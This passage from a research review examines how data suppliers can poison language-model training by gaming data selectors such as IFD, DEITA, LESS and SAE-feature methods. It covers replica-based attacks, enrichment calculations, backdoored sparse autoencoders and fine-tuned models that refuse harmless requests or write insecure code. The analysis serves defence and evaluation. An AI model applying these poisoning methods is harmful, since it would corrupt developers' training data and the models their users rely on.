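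The target is also harder to match. Li and colleagues aimed at the features of one known text, whereas MoNA's target is an average over several examples, and those examples may be private. Under a coverage rule, the supplier has to guess which features the selection still lacks, and some of those may be dead, meaning no wording will activate them.

A record must also teach the model its payload. One odd token in a long answer would probably leave the payload intact, which is an advantage over rewriting the whole record. But the token might lower the record's score under a quality grader such as the one H-MSAE uses, or a person checking samples might notice it. The synonym test kept the text natural but did not try to find the most effective synonym. In the case most relevant to data selection, which falls between these experiments, a supplier chooses the best of many natural versions of a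 long record. The robustness study did not cover this case, and the researchers did not train a model on any of the altered texts.

These are reasons to doubt that changing one token would beat a working selector. They are weaker reasons to trust the selector, because a supplier writes the entire record and can change more than one token. In the invented example, the supplier got the insecure script past the similarity rule by surrounding it with genuine advice about routers. The text really was about home networks, so the features were correct, and a perfectly robust SAE would have given the record the same high score. A supplier can therefore game a relevance score with relevant text even when every feature works as intended, and unstable features give them another way to cheat.

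### No direct attack so far

As of late 2026, no one has published an end-to-end attack on a selector that uses SAE features. Such an attack would involve placing poisoned text in a pool, letting the selector choose from it, and showing that training on the chosen records changed the model's behaviour. Existing studies cover parts of this sequence. Li and colleagues moved features without running a selector, while the experiments with MoNA, GreedSelect and H-MSAE ran selectors on pools without a hostile supplier.

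*Follow the Features* (2026) introduces another selector of this kind. It ranks features by how strongly and how consistently they appear across a dataset, then uses the ranking to choose records. It also includes some lower-ranked features to add variety. An outside supplier would struggle to predict the ranking because it depends on everyone's data, but one who contributed a large part of the pool might be able to shift the ranking as well as their own scores.

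Someone could also tamper with the SAE itself, since developers often download SAEs that others have trained. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered SAEs so that a language model would add unrequested code to its answers whenever the SAE was running inside it. They tested this on three models with a harmless line of code, and also made a version that responded to a cue in the prompt. Their attack changed the decoder but not the encoder.

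The attack would therefore not change the scores that MoNA and similar selectors assign, because they use only the encoder. It could affect *Teach the Way It Thinks*, whose selection step compares gradients with directions taken from the decoder. A tampered encoder would be a more general threat, because it could directly raise the scores of chosen records. Ahlers and colleagues did not test either possibility.

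The closest published attack on a whole selection pipeline is by Ren and colleagues, who tested six selectors based on influence, difficulty, quality grades or the variety of tags attached to a record. None uses SAE features, and the team explicitly left out LARF. But the attack does not depend on the kind of score. The supplier uses a replica of the selector to choose among several versions of a poisoned record, and a supplier with a replica of MoNA could do the same without gradient search.

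## Can a data supplier make harmful records score highly?

Ren and colleagues wrote poisoned records, tested whether published selectors would pick them, and fine-tuned models on some of the resulting selections. For each of their three payloads, at least one selector kept far more poison than a random draw would have. They call the attack utility-hijacking because the supplier exploits the developer's measure of a record's usefulness without tampering with the selector. Results varied widely, and a score that raised the share of one payload could exclude another almost completely. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in what the scores measure.

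### What IFD, DEITA and AlpaGasus measure

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced a score called Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD). It uses a language model's loss, which is high when the model finds a text hard to predict. The selector computes the average loss on the answer twice, with and without the instruction in front of it:

IFD = loss on the answer after the instruction / loss on the answer alone

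Suppose the correct answer to the question about resetting a router has a loss of 2.0 on its own and 0.8 after the question. Its IFD is 0.4, which means the question makes the answer much easier to predict. A polite refusal might have losses of 1.5 and 1.4, for an IFD of 0.93, because the same sentence could follow almost any question.

Li and colleagues keep the records with the highest scores, on the theory that a model has most to learn where the instruction doesn't yet help it much in predicting the answer. They discard records that score above 1, because an instruction that makes its answer harder to predict probably doesn't match it. In the invented example, selecting by IFD would therefore favor the refusal over the correct answer.

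The evidence for IFD is mixed on data that no one has manipulated. A model fine-tuned on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD, from a set of 52,002 instruction records, beat one fine-tuned on the full set. Human reviewers preferred the first model in 49 of 100 comparisons and the second in 26. But *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested IFD on a lower-quality pool, and the resulting model scored 2.46 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, compared with 4.93 for random selection. On a better pool, the two methods were about equal.

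Liu and colleagues designed a selector, DEITA, to measure complexity and quality. They had ChatGPT rewrite 2,000 instructions five times each, making them more complex each time, and then grade all six versions of each instruction together. This revealed small differences that ChatGPT missed when it graded records one at a time. They trained a smaller model to predict these grades. They trained a second model the same way to predict answer quality, using answers that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more helpful, relevant and detailed.

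DEITA multiplies the two predictions to score a record. The original method then goes down the ranking and skips any record too similar to one it has already chosen. Ren and colleagues describe a pipeline that keeps the k highest-scoring records, so they seem to have left out this check. It might have removed some of the poisoned records if they resembled one another.

For the simpler *AlpaGasus* method, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of each answer in the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5. They kept the records that scored at least 4.5, which left 9,229 of 52,002. Ren and colleagues ranked records by grade and applied a fixed budget instead of a threshold.

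None of the three scores directly measures whether a record is safe to train on. AlpaGasus comes closest for false facts, because it rates records for accuracy.

### Raising the score without losing the payload

Raising a record's score can conflict with keeping its payload intact. Making a refusal more helpful would raise its DEITA score, but it would no longer be a refusal. With insecure code, the supplier can avoid this conflict by improving the explanation or asking for a more complicated program while leaving the security hole in place.

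Ren and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by setting the payload first. For each instruction, a language model writes several versions of the record, all meant to contain the payload. The attacker scores them with a replica of the selector and submits the highest-scoring version that still contains the payload. This takes a single pass, and the attacker doesn't have to train a model.

Choosing among a few versions can make a large difference because the developer sees only the best one. An average record has a 15% chance of selection when the budget is 15%. If eight versions each had that chance independently, the probability that at least one would score above the cutoff would be 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. However, versions of the same record are not independent because they share an instruction and a payload, and if the payload lowers the score too much, every version may fail.

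### How selection concentrates poison

The enrichment factor E can be calculated from the chances that poisoned and clean records have of being selected. Suppose the pool has N records, m of them poisoned, and the selector keeps k. The poison rate is r = m/N and the budget is b = k/N. Let S_p be the fraction of poisoned records that the selector keeps, and S_c the fraction of clean ones. The kept records are then

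k = m S_p + (N − m) S_c

Dividing by N gives

b = r S_p + (1 − r) S_c

Poison makes up m S_p / k of the selected set, and E is that share divided by m/N. The m cancels, which leaves N S_p / k, or S_p / b. Substituting for b gives

**E = S_p / (r S_p + (1 − r) S_c)**

Selection raises the poisoned share of the data whenever poisoned records are more likely than clean ones to make the cutoff. If selection keeps a fraction b of all records, it can multiply the poisoned share by at most 1/b, because it can't keep more than all of the poisoned records. At a 15% budget, that limit is 6.67.

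The insecure-code experiment reached that ceiling. The pool held 1,488 records, of which 93 were poisoned, a rate of 6.25%. The developer's budget was 223 records, and DEITA put all 93 poisoned records among them. It kept only 130 of the 1,395 clean records, so S_p was 1 and S_c was 0.093:

E = 1 / (0.0625 × 1 + 0.9375 × 0.093) = 6.67

Poisoned records made up about 6% of the pool but 42% of the selected set. A random draw of the same size would have kept about 14 poisoned records.

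A supplier doesn't need to provide much of the pool for this to happen. Ren and colleagues ran an experiment that used IFD to select 5% of a pool poisoned with false facts, and enrichment rose when they lowered the poison rate. The table converts their results to a pool of 10,000 records, from which the selector keeps 500.

| Poison rate | Poisoned records in pool | Poisoned records kept | Poison's share of the selected set | E |
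|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 352 | 70% | 7.04 |
| 1% | 100 | 54 | 11% | 10.78 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 32 | 6% | 12.81 |

At the 10% rate, poisoned records compete with one another for places. Even if all 1,000 outscored every clean record, half would miss the cutoff. When the pool contains fewer poisoned records, lower-scoring clean records fill more of the places, so the cutoff falls and each poisoned record is more likely to be selected. That probability rises from 35% to 64% over the three rows, and E rises with it because the budget stays the same.

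But a higher E doesn't mean that the developer ends up with more poison, because E is a ratio. The poison's share of the selected set is r × E, which falls from 70% to 6%, and the number of poisoned records falls too. Small suppliers are still a worry, because one who contributed 1% of the pool would account for 11% of the training data.

A larger budget generally lowers enrichment. Ren and colleagues saw this between budgets of 10% and 40% for the three combinations of selector and payload they checked. Some of the trends reversed slightly below 10%.

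### Which selectors kept which payloads

The next table gives enrichment at a 15% budget for the records the attacker chose with a replica. The LESS selector estimates how much training on a record would help with a target task. "Selection only" means that no model was trained for that measurement.

| Payload | Selector | E | Effect of fine-tuning on the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
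| | LESS | 5.18 | Refusals reached 19% |
| | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Truthfulness fell by 7.2 points |
| | IFD | 3.63 | Selection only |
| | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Truthfulness fell by 0.3 points |
| | LESS | 0.09 | Selection only |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure outputs rose from 0% to 57% |
| | IFD | 0 | Selection only |

Every selector tested on more than one payload concentrated at least one of them. DEITA resisted refusals but concentrated false facts and insecure code. IFD concentrated refusals but resisted insecure code, and LESS concentrated refusals but excluded nearly all the false facts. AlpaGasus resisted false facts, but it was tested on no other payload, so this result is weak evidence of how it would treat insecure code. Ren and colleagues propose a defence based on these differences, in which two selectors must both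 rank a record highly.

The definitions of the scores suggest explanations for these results, but the experiments did not test them. DEITA's quality model learned to give high scores to helpful, detailed answers, and a refusal is neither helpful nor detailed. IFD is higher for answers that depend little on the instruction, as is the case for many refusals. A request for a specific program makes the code that follows much easier to predict, so code tends to get a low IFD whether or not it is secure. The same request scores highly on DEITA because it is complex, and nothing in DEITA's definition would lower the score of an otherwise good answer for having a security hole.

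For refusals, the researchers also measured enrichment without choosing among versions. Under IFD, it was 1.21, so the selector kept about 18% of the poison. Choosing the best version raised enrichment to 6.07, so the selector kept about 91%. Under LESS, it raised enrichment from 1.85 to 5.18 with Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.93 to 5.67 with Llama 3 8B. Under DEITA, enrichment rose from 0.27 to 0.93, which only brought the refusals close to the average record's chance of selection.

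This comparison is the clearest evidence that a supplier can game the scores. There is no equivalent comparison for false facts or insecure code. The 93 insecure records might have done just as well under DEITA if the supplier hadn't used a replica. That would mean the score ignores security, so even a careless supplier could submit insecure code that scores highly.

### What the fine-tuned models did

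The insecure code contained three kinds of flaw: running user input as a system command, failing to verify the certificate on a secure connection, and loading untrusted data in a way that can execute it as code. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the poisoned selection with three random seeds. A rule-based detector found these flaws in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 outputs. Models fine-tuned without the poison produced none.

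The three runs show that the effect doesn't depend on one lucky training run. But they don't exactly match the pool of 1,488 records, because the researchers narrowed their analysis to the three kinds of flaw after training the models, then retested those models instead of retraining them. The 57% figure therefore measures the effect of training on a closely related poisoned selection, not on exactly those 223 records.

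False facts had a smaller effect. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was used to measure how often the model preferred the true answer in a list. On Qwen3-32B, poisoned records selected by IFD lowered this score by an average of 6.2 percentage points over three seeds (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.9). Replacing the false statements with true ones in the same style raised the score instead, which suggests that the false content, not the writing style, caused the drop.

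The 94% refusal rate is the most dramatic result, but it would be hard to reproduce exactly because the researchers used a hosted language model to identify refusals and did not record which one. The model's labels closely matched human judgments on the 400 answers they checked.

Ordinary capability tests would probably have missed all of these harms. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model trained to refuse scored 73.0 and the clean version scored 73.2. The false-fact models' scores changed by about one point at most. On HumanEval, which checks whether code works but not whether it is secure, the insecure-code models lost an average of 0.41 percentage points, less than the variation between seeds.

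### A larger scoring model kept more poison

A developer might hope that a more capable model would recognise bad records and give them lower scores. Ren and colleagues found the opposite with IFD and false facts. Using the same pool and a 5% budget, they computed the score with models from the Qwen3 family:

| Scoring model | E | Poisoned records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.84 | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.12 | 26% |
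| Qwen3-32B | 7.04 | 35% |

The formula for IFD offers a possible explanation. A larger model may have learned more of the facts that the poison contradicts. For a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a question asking for the capital does less to make the false answer "Sydney" predictable, or makes it less predictable. This raises the score. A developer could check this explanation by scoring true and false answers to the same questions with models of several sizes.

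The result comes from one selector, one payload and one family of models, with a single seed, and no model was trained on the selected data, so it doesn't show that larger scoring models are worse in general. An AlpaGasus-style grader should catch more false facts as its knowledge grows, because it uses that knowledge to lower the grade.

Such a grader also has weaknesses. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against 15 kinds of adversarial attack and cites earlier work in which small changes to a text altered its grade. The attack by Ren and colleagues only picked the best-graded version of a false answer, so a supplier who also wrote text to manipulate the grader might get more false facts past AlpaGasus.

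### Can a developer spot a vulnerable selector before training?

Enrichment depends on the top of the ranking, so the average scores of clean and poisoned records can be misleading. Poisoned records with a low average score can still fill the selected set if some of them score extremely well. Ren and colleagues therefore measure what they call a tail statistic. They find the cutoff that would select the top 15% of the clean records alone, then calculate the share of poisoned records that score above it.

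| Payload and selector | Poison above the clean cutoff | E |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, DEITA | 100% | 6.67 |
| False facts, IFD | 62.4% | 3.63 |
| False facts, DEITA | 59.6% | 3.59 |
| False facts, LESS | 0.8% | 0.09 |
| False facts, AlpaGasus | 0% | 0.17 |
| Insecure code, IFD | 0% | 0 |

The gap between the top three rows and the bottom three is wide, but six combinations are too few to set a reliable threshold, and none of them involves refusals. The separation is also less impressive than it looks, because a high tail statistic almost has to go with high enrichment. Enrichment is S_p divided by the budget, and the tail statistic is nearly S_p, measured against a slightly different cutoff.

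The statistic is still useful as a test. A developer can write or collect some poisoned records, score them with the selector and count how many it would select. This takes one scoring pass instead of a training run. The test covers only the payloads the developer thought of, and it cannot find unlabelled poison in a pool. It also doesn't measure how much harm the selected records would do.

### A second attack, on a trained quality scorer

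Another preprint from October 2026, *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with a different kind of record, one that makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Its main selector was DataMan, a small language model trained to grade the quality of text.

The researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 1,900 clean ones and used a selector to remove the records with the lowest scores. When the poisoned records were openly harmful, only 30 remained after the selector removed 10% of the pool, and none remained after it removed 90%. The researchers then had a language model rewrite records, and kept versions that had a high quality score and a predicted effect on training similar to that of openly harmful records. When they started from harmful records, 91 or 92 of the 100 rewritten versions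 remained after the selector removed 90% of the pool.

When the selector had kept 200 records, poison made up about 46% of the training set, compared with 5% of the pool. This is an enrichment factor of about 9 out of a possible 10. Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on these selections and graded their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The models averaged between 3.30 and 4.01, compared with about 1.7 for models fine-tuned on clean data that had gone through the same filtering.

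The rewritten records would also be hard to catch by reading. Several of the published examples look like ordinary advice, such as how to discipline a pet humanely. A safety classifier flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful records but only 7 of the rewritten ones. Unlike a false fact or a security hole, the harm in these records isn't something an expert could point to in the text.

Selecting data by IFD can raise the share of harmful records even when nobody wrote or rewrote them to score highly. Li and colleagues tested Superfiltering, which computes IFD with a small model, on two sets of openly harmful records. With one set, the harmful share of the data rose after selection because the method removed harmless records at a higher rate.

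### More poison, or more harmful poison?

Selection could increase harm only by admitting more poisoned records, or it could also favor the most harmful ones. Ren and colleagues tested this for false facts by holding the number of poisoned records constant. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 625 clean records plus 200 poisoned ones that IFD had selected from a set of 500, and then on the same clean records plus 200 poisoned ones drawn at random from that set.

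On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the scores of the model trained on IFD's choices and the model trained on random ones both fell from 36.2% to 30.7%. When the models wrote their own answers, truthfulness fell by 3.8 points with IFD's choices and 4.8 points with the random ones. IFD's choices were therefore no more harmful than a random draw. In this case, selection seems to matter because it changes how many poisoned records get in. A random selection of 825 records from the full pool of 5,500 would have contained only about 75 poisoned ones.

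This control used one seed, so it could have missed a modest difference. It also didn't test refusals or insecure code. For refusals, the results suggest that the number of poisoned records selected isn't the only factor. IFD and LESS both concentrated the poison heavily, with enrichment of 6.07 and 5.18, but refusals reached 94% with IFD and 19% with LESS. The two selectors may have kept different refusals, or the clean records that LESS chose may have done more to counteract them. Finding out would require an equal-count control for this payload.

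*Pick Your Poison* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the choice of records can matter. In its backdoor experiments with Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded between 3% and 80% of the time depending on which records carried the trigger, while the number of poisoned records, the trigger and the clean data stayed the same. IFD did no better than chance at finding the most damaging records, which isn't surprising because it was never designed to find them. An attacker could look for them deliberately, as Li and colleagues did when they chose versions by their predicted effect on training.

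The share of poisoned records probably matters as well as their number. Training Qwen3-32B on all 5,500 records, of which 500 (9%) were poisoned, lowered its truthfulness by 3.4 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Training it on the selected set, which contained 200 poisoned records (24%), lowered its truthfulness by 6.2 points. The two training runs also differed greatly in length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the share.

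The second preprint gives similar evidence for one model, Llama 2 7B. Training on the unfiltered pool of 100 rewritten harmful records and 1,900 clean ones gave it a harm score of 2.55. When the selector removed 90% of the pool, leaving 91 of the harmful records and 109 clean ones, training on the rest gave a score of 3.30. The score hardly changed for the other two models. The share of harmful records may matter more for payloads without a trigger than for the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, because clean records about ordinary requests can directly contradict a payload that has no trigger.

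### How good does the attacker's replica have to be?

A supplier without access to the developer's selector would have to guess which scoring method it uses. Records written to score well under IFD might score poorly under DEITA, as the results for refusals suggest.

An attacker doesn't seem to need an exact copy of the scoring model. Ren and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to choose among versions of false-fact records, then ran the selection for a 32-billion-parameter model. Enrichment was 7.07, so the attacker lost little, if anything, by using the smaller model as a replica. But this was an easy test of transfer, because both models were from the Qwen3 family and both used the IFD score.

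In a harder test, Li and colleagues optimised records against DataMan and submitted them to two other selectors, DEITA and QuRater, which also use trained models to judge quality. At every level of filtering, the rewritten records survived more often than openly harmful records or harmless-looking poisoned records made with an earlier method, and they still weakened refusals in the models trained on them. A supplier who knows only that a developer selects for good writing may therefore be able to optimise records against any public quality scorer. Neither team tested this on a company's private selector.

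## Are scores based on influence, gradients or uncertainty harder to game?

Influence, gradient and uncertainty scores could be harder to game than quality grades. A quality grader gives a record the same grade whichever model the developer trains, but these scores depend on the model and its stage of training, so text that scores well with one model may score badly with another. An outside supplier rarely has the developer's partly trained model. In published attacks, the protection ranged from nearly complete to nearly absent, depending on the score and how closely the attacker could imitate the model.

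### Influence in one formula

A gradient is a list with one number per parameter. Each number tells how fast the loss on a record would rise if that parameter increased. Training on the record moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The same step also lowers the loss on a target example if the two gradients point in similar directions. Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, give the usual approximation:

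change in loss on the target ≈ −η (G_target · G_record)

Each G is a gradient and η is the step size. The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (3, 1) and the record's is (2, −1). The dot product is 6 − 1 = 5, so with η = 0.01, training on the record should lower the target's loss by about 0.05. A record with the gradient (−2, 1) would raise it by the same amount.

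*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) builds a selector on this idea. Real models have billions of parameters, so storing a full gradient for every record is impractical. LESS instead adds a small set of trainable parameters to the model, trains them briefly on part of the pool, and saves several snapshots during training. At each snapshot, it computes gradients for only the added parameters and compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.

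LESS scores a record by its average similarity to the target examples over the snapshots (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*). For the pool records, it uses the update that the training algorithm would make, which differs somewhat from the plain gradient. It measures similarity by the cosine, which divides the product by the lengths of both lists. In the example above, the cosine is 5/7.07, or 0.71, and would stay at 0.71 if the record's gradient were ten times as large. Computing the gradients took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, while the selection took less than a minute.

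### A cheaper version of the same score

Zhang and colleagues reduce the computation by using only the gradient of the output layer, the last step of the model, which turns an activation into a probability for each possible next token. Their method, LESSER, can compute this gradient as the model processes the text, without the slower backward pass that a full gradient requires. For a pool of 197,196 records, they estimate that LESSER needs 3.2 hours on one A100 and LESS needs 56.2 hours.

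At each token, the output-layer gradient combines the model's error (its predicted probabilities minus the correct answer) with its activation. Before any normalising, the product for one token of the record and one token of a target example is therefore

(error · error) × (activation · activation)

A token raises the record's score when the model's internal state and prediction error are both similar to those on the target examples. This test is stricter than MoNA's comparison of features. Padding the insecure Python script with ordinary advice about routers raised its MoNA score, but it might not work here. If the model can already predict that advice, its errors there are small and the padding adds little to the gradient. The supplier would need advice that the model mispredicts in the same way as the target examples, which is hard to find without the model or a good replica.

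In ordinary data, the two methods choose very different records. When each selected 5,000 records for Llama 2 7B, they shared only about 360, compared with about 127 expected from two random draws. Models fine-tuned on their selections still performed similarly, with an average gap of 1.3 points across models, tasks and budgets. But the gap between LESSER and random selection averaged only 2.6 points, so this comparison is a fairly weak test of whether the two methods are interchangeable.

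The LESS and LESSER rankings of the whole pool were moderately correlated, with a median of 0.52, so some of the gain from optimising a record against one would probably carry over to the other. The small overlap is only weak evidence that a record written to score well with LESS would fail with LESSER, because honest records near the cutoff can easily swap places, whereas a supplier could aim for text that ranks far above it under both.

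Zhang and colleagues did not test LESSER on text written to raise its score. Their closest experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. They replaced the rewards for half of the available problems with coin flips. These corrupted problems made up 29.7% of LESSER's selection, compared with 27.3% for full gradients and about half for a random draw. Gradient scores can therefore help exclude some useless data, but the random rewards were not designed to get past the selector.

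### Raising the credit for a supplier's data

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a developer who pays data providers according to their data's influence on the trained model. For each validation example, the 100 most influential training examples earn a fixed payment. This resembles running top-k selection once per validation example, except that the developer has already trained on the data.

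A dishonest provider learns from one round of training and submits altered data in the next. Wang and colleagues assumed that most of the training data stays the same between rounds. In most of the image experiments, the developer trained on 10,000 examples in the first round and 11,000 in the second, 100 of them from the dishonest provider.

The Shadow attack requires knowing the training algorithm and the kind of data the developer uses, but not the actual data or model. The provider trains 50 replicas of the model on similar data and alters its own examples so that their gradients align better with those of likely validation examples. The Outlier attack requires only the ability to query the developer's earlier model. The provider makes small changes to its examples that lower the model's confidence in the correct label, because low-confidence examples tend to have large gradients and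 therefore a large influence.

The table gives the provider's share of the payments after each attack, as a multiple of its share with unaltered data. The influence function and TRAK compare gradients after adjusting for the rest of the training data. Data Shapley estimates what an example adds to many different training sets.

| Data | Model | Attribution method | Shadow attack | Outlier attack |
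|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: MNIST digits | Logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Images: a smaller set of digits | Small neural network | Data Shapley | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Images: MNIST digits | Convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Images: CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Text: Shakespeare | NanoGPT | TRAK | Not tested | 2.6 |

Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the MNIST shares and raised the CIFAR-10 share to only 1.3 times its original level. The attacks also worked when the developer added cropped or distorted copies of the images to the training data, and when it paid only for influence on validation examples that the model classified correctly. In those tests, the provider's share rose to between 2.1 and 8.4 times its original level.

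The evidence from text is much more limited. NanoGPT was a four-layer model that read 64 characters at a time. The provider's share of the payments rose from 0.35% to 0.92% after it altered 20 passages. The attack replaced up to 15 characters in a passage, which would probably leave misspellings that a quality filter or a reader would notice, whereas the changes to the images were barely visible.

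It is also unclear whether the Outlier attack would work on LESS. Wang and colleagues attribute its success partly to the larger gradients of surprising examples, but LESS compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size. The Shadow attack is a more serious concern for LESS because it can change a gradient's direction as well as its size. Neither attack had to preserve a payload, and nobody has tried either on LESS.

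### When the party computing the scores cheats

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) studies an adversary who trains the model and uses it to compute the influence scores, but doesn't change the training data. The adversary searches for a model with nearly the same accuracy as an honestly trained one, but whose influence scores rank the training examples differently. The study therefore doesn't show that a supplier can game influence scores by writing text.

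The experiments used linear classifiers on top of image features. The adversary tried to make a randomly chosen training image the most influential. Across three datasets, it succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images while keeping its model's accuracy within three percentage points of the honest model's. When the adversary was allowed to lose more accuracy, its best success rate was 94%. Yadav and colleagues also prove that some examples have influence scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

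For data selection, the risk would arise when a developer pays another company to score the pool or downloads a scoring model from an untrusted source. The result also shows that accuracy alone doesn't determine an influence ranking, so a supplier's replica could match the developer's model on every benchmark and still rank records differently. But these models came from a deliberate search, so the study doesn't show how much two honestly trained models would disagree.

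### Poison that a model finds uncertain

The clearest attack on selection by uncertainty comes from active learning, in which a model chooses unlabelled examples for people to label and then trains on them. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three common selection rules on images. Entropy selects images where the model spreads its probability over many classes, least confidence selects those whose most likely class has a low probability, and margin selects those whose two most likely classes are nearly tied.

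The attacker wants a backdoor that makes the model assign any image with a faint trigger pattern to a chosen class. They add the pattern to real images of that class, so human labellers still label them correctly. They also slightly change the noise, blur and brightness, and keep the versions with the highest entropy. To measure entropy, the attacker needs full access to the model that will select the data.

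In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, poison made up 0.5% of the pool. The model selected 1% of the pool in each of ten rounds and trained on the new images after every round. The table gives the share of the poison that the model had selected after ten rounds. Attack success is how often the trained model assigned test images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

| Selection rule | Poison selected before optimising | Poison selected after optimising | Enrichment after optimising | Attack success after optimising |
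|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 0.9 | 16.4% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 8.9 | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 9.6 | 48.2% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 3.6 | 30.0% |

With a 10% budget, selecting by entropy or least confidence brought enrichment close to its maximum of 10. Selecting by margin picked up much less of the poison, probably because the attacker had optimised for entropy.

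Getting more poison selected would not have helped the attack much. When the researchers forced all the poison to be selected in the first round, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time, about the same as with entropy and least confidence. With a different trigger on SVHN, a set of house-number images, the entropy rule selected all the poison, but the attack succeeded only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. The paper's headline success rate of 94% also comes from SVHN, with the first trigger and 1% poison, but random selection gave 75% to 84% there.

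Nearly all the poisoned images that entropy selected were in the first of ten rounds, where they made up about 45% of the batch. Zhi and colleagues suggest that training had moved the boundaries between classes, so the model was no longer uncertain about the remaining poison. The model had also just trained on many images with the same trigger, which could have made it more confident about the rest.

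The attack failed when the attacker optimised the poison against a different model. The poison was selected, and the attack succeeded, only about as often as under random selection, even when the two models differed only in their random starting parameters. Standard techniques for making attacks transfer, such as optimising against several models at once, didn't help. Zhi and colleagues report this result without publishing the figures, so the size of any remaining effect is unknown. They also propose randomising or combining selection rules so that an attacker has no fixed rule to optimise against.

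### How much a replica restores

Wang and colleagues found much better transfer. On CIFAR-10, images altered using replicas with the developer's own architecture, ResNet-18, raised the provider's share by a factor of 2.2, and those altered using the smaller ResNet-9 raised it by a factor of 2.1. The provider also didn't need to know which attribution method the developer used, since the same altered images gained influence under all three.

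The two attacks had different standards for success, which may explain part of the contrast. Doubling the provider's share on CIFAR-10 meant raising it from about 1% of the payments to 2%, whereas an attack on active learning has to get each image into the most uncertain 1% of the pool in some round. Uncertainty also depends on the exact boundaries between classes, which can differ between two equally accurate models.

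Apart from the small Shakespeare experiment, all three attack studies in this section used images or other non-text data, so their results are a poor guide to how well attacks transfer between language models. The active-learning attack relied on slight changes in noise and brightness, whereas suppliers of text can choose among natural rewordings, and related models may well respond to the differences between these in similar ways. Ren and colleagues lost little by using a smaller replica from the same family for IFD, which also depends on a particular model.

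LESS did much worse than random selection against a supplier with a faithful replica. It concentrated refusals by a factor of more than 5, and the trained model refused 19% of harmless requests. When Ren and colleagues drew the same number of records at random from the poisoned pool, the factor was 1.11 and the trained model refused 1% of harmless requests.

To build such a replica, a supplier needs the base model, the target examples and something close to the developer's brief initial training. The first two may be public, as they were for MoNA. Keeping the target examples private might not help much if the supplier knows the task, since the Shadow attack succeeded with validation examples that were only similar to the real ones. Keeping the random projection secret would add almost no protection, because a supplier can compare the uncompressed gradients.

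That leaves the initial training, which depends on the developer's own data pool. LESSER skips this step and scores records with the unmodified base model. If that model is public and the supplier has the target examples, the supplier can replicate the scoring exactly.

The computation these scores require doesn't protect the developer either, because a supplier only has to score its own drafts, not the whole pool as the developer does. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues measured, LESS takes about one second per record. A supplier that wrote eight versions of each of 100 poisoned records could score them all in about 14 minutes, plus the time for the initial training. LESSER would take less than a minute.

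A developer could therefore gain some protection by scoring with a private model and retraining it before each new delivery of data. The amount of protection would depend on how much the private model's scores differ from those of the public model it started from, which nobody has measured for LESS. A developer could test this by running the initial training twice on different data, choosing poisoned records with one model and scoring them with the other. If those records still ranked near the top, keeping the model private would offer little protection.

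## Do learned quality filters keep adversarial web text out?

Learned quality filters remove a lot of garbled web text, but they aren't trained to reject well-written falsehoods. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) predicted that poison in plain English, such as a claim that one company's printers beat another's, would get past most filters. They thought perplexity-based filters might catch gibberish. Their experiments put the poison straight into the training data, so they didn't test the prediction. Two groups have since run natural-looking poison through public filters. In several of their tests, it passed about as often as comparable ordinary text, though most ordinary web text doesn't pass either.

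### What a quality filter learns

To train a filter, developers collect examples of text they want and text they don't, then fit a small classifier to tell them apart. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) describe two such classifiers, which they used to build a 10-trillion-token corpus at IBM. They trained one on 400,000 documents, half good examples and half bad. A language model had written 190,000 of the 200,000 good ones, including textbooks, blog posts and stories. The other 10,000 were web pages that a language model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. The bad examples were pages rated 2 or less.

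The second classifier came from DataComp-LM (DCLM), an open pretraining dataset. Its good examples were instructions paired with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Each classifier scores a document from 0 to 1 to express its confidence that the document belongs with the good examples. Because none of the labels recorded whether a document was true, the score measures only how closely a document resembles those examples.

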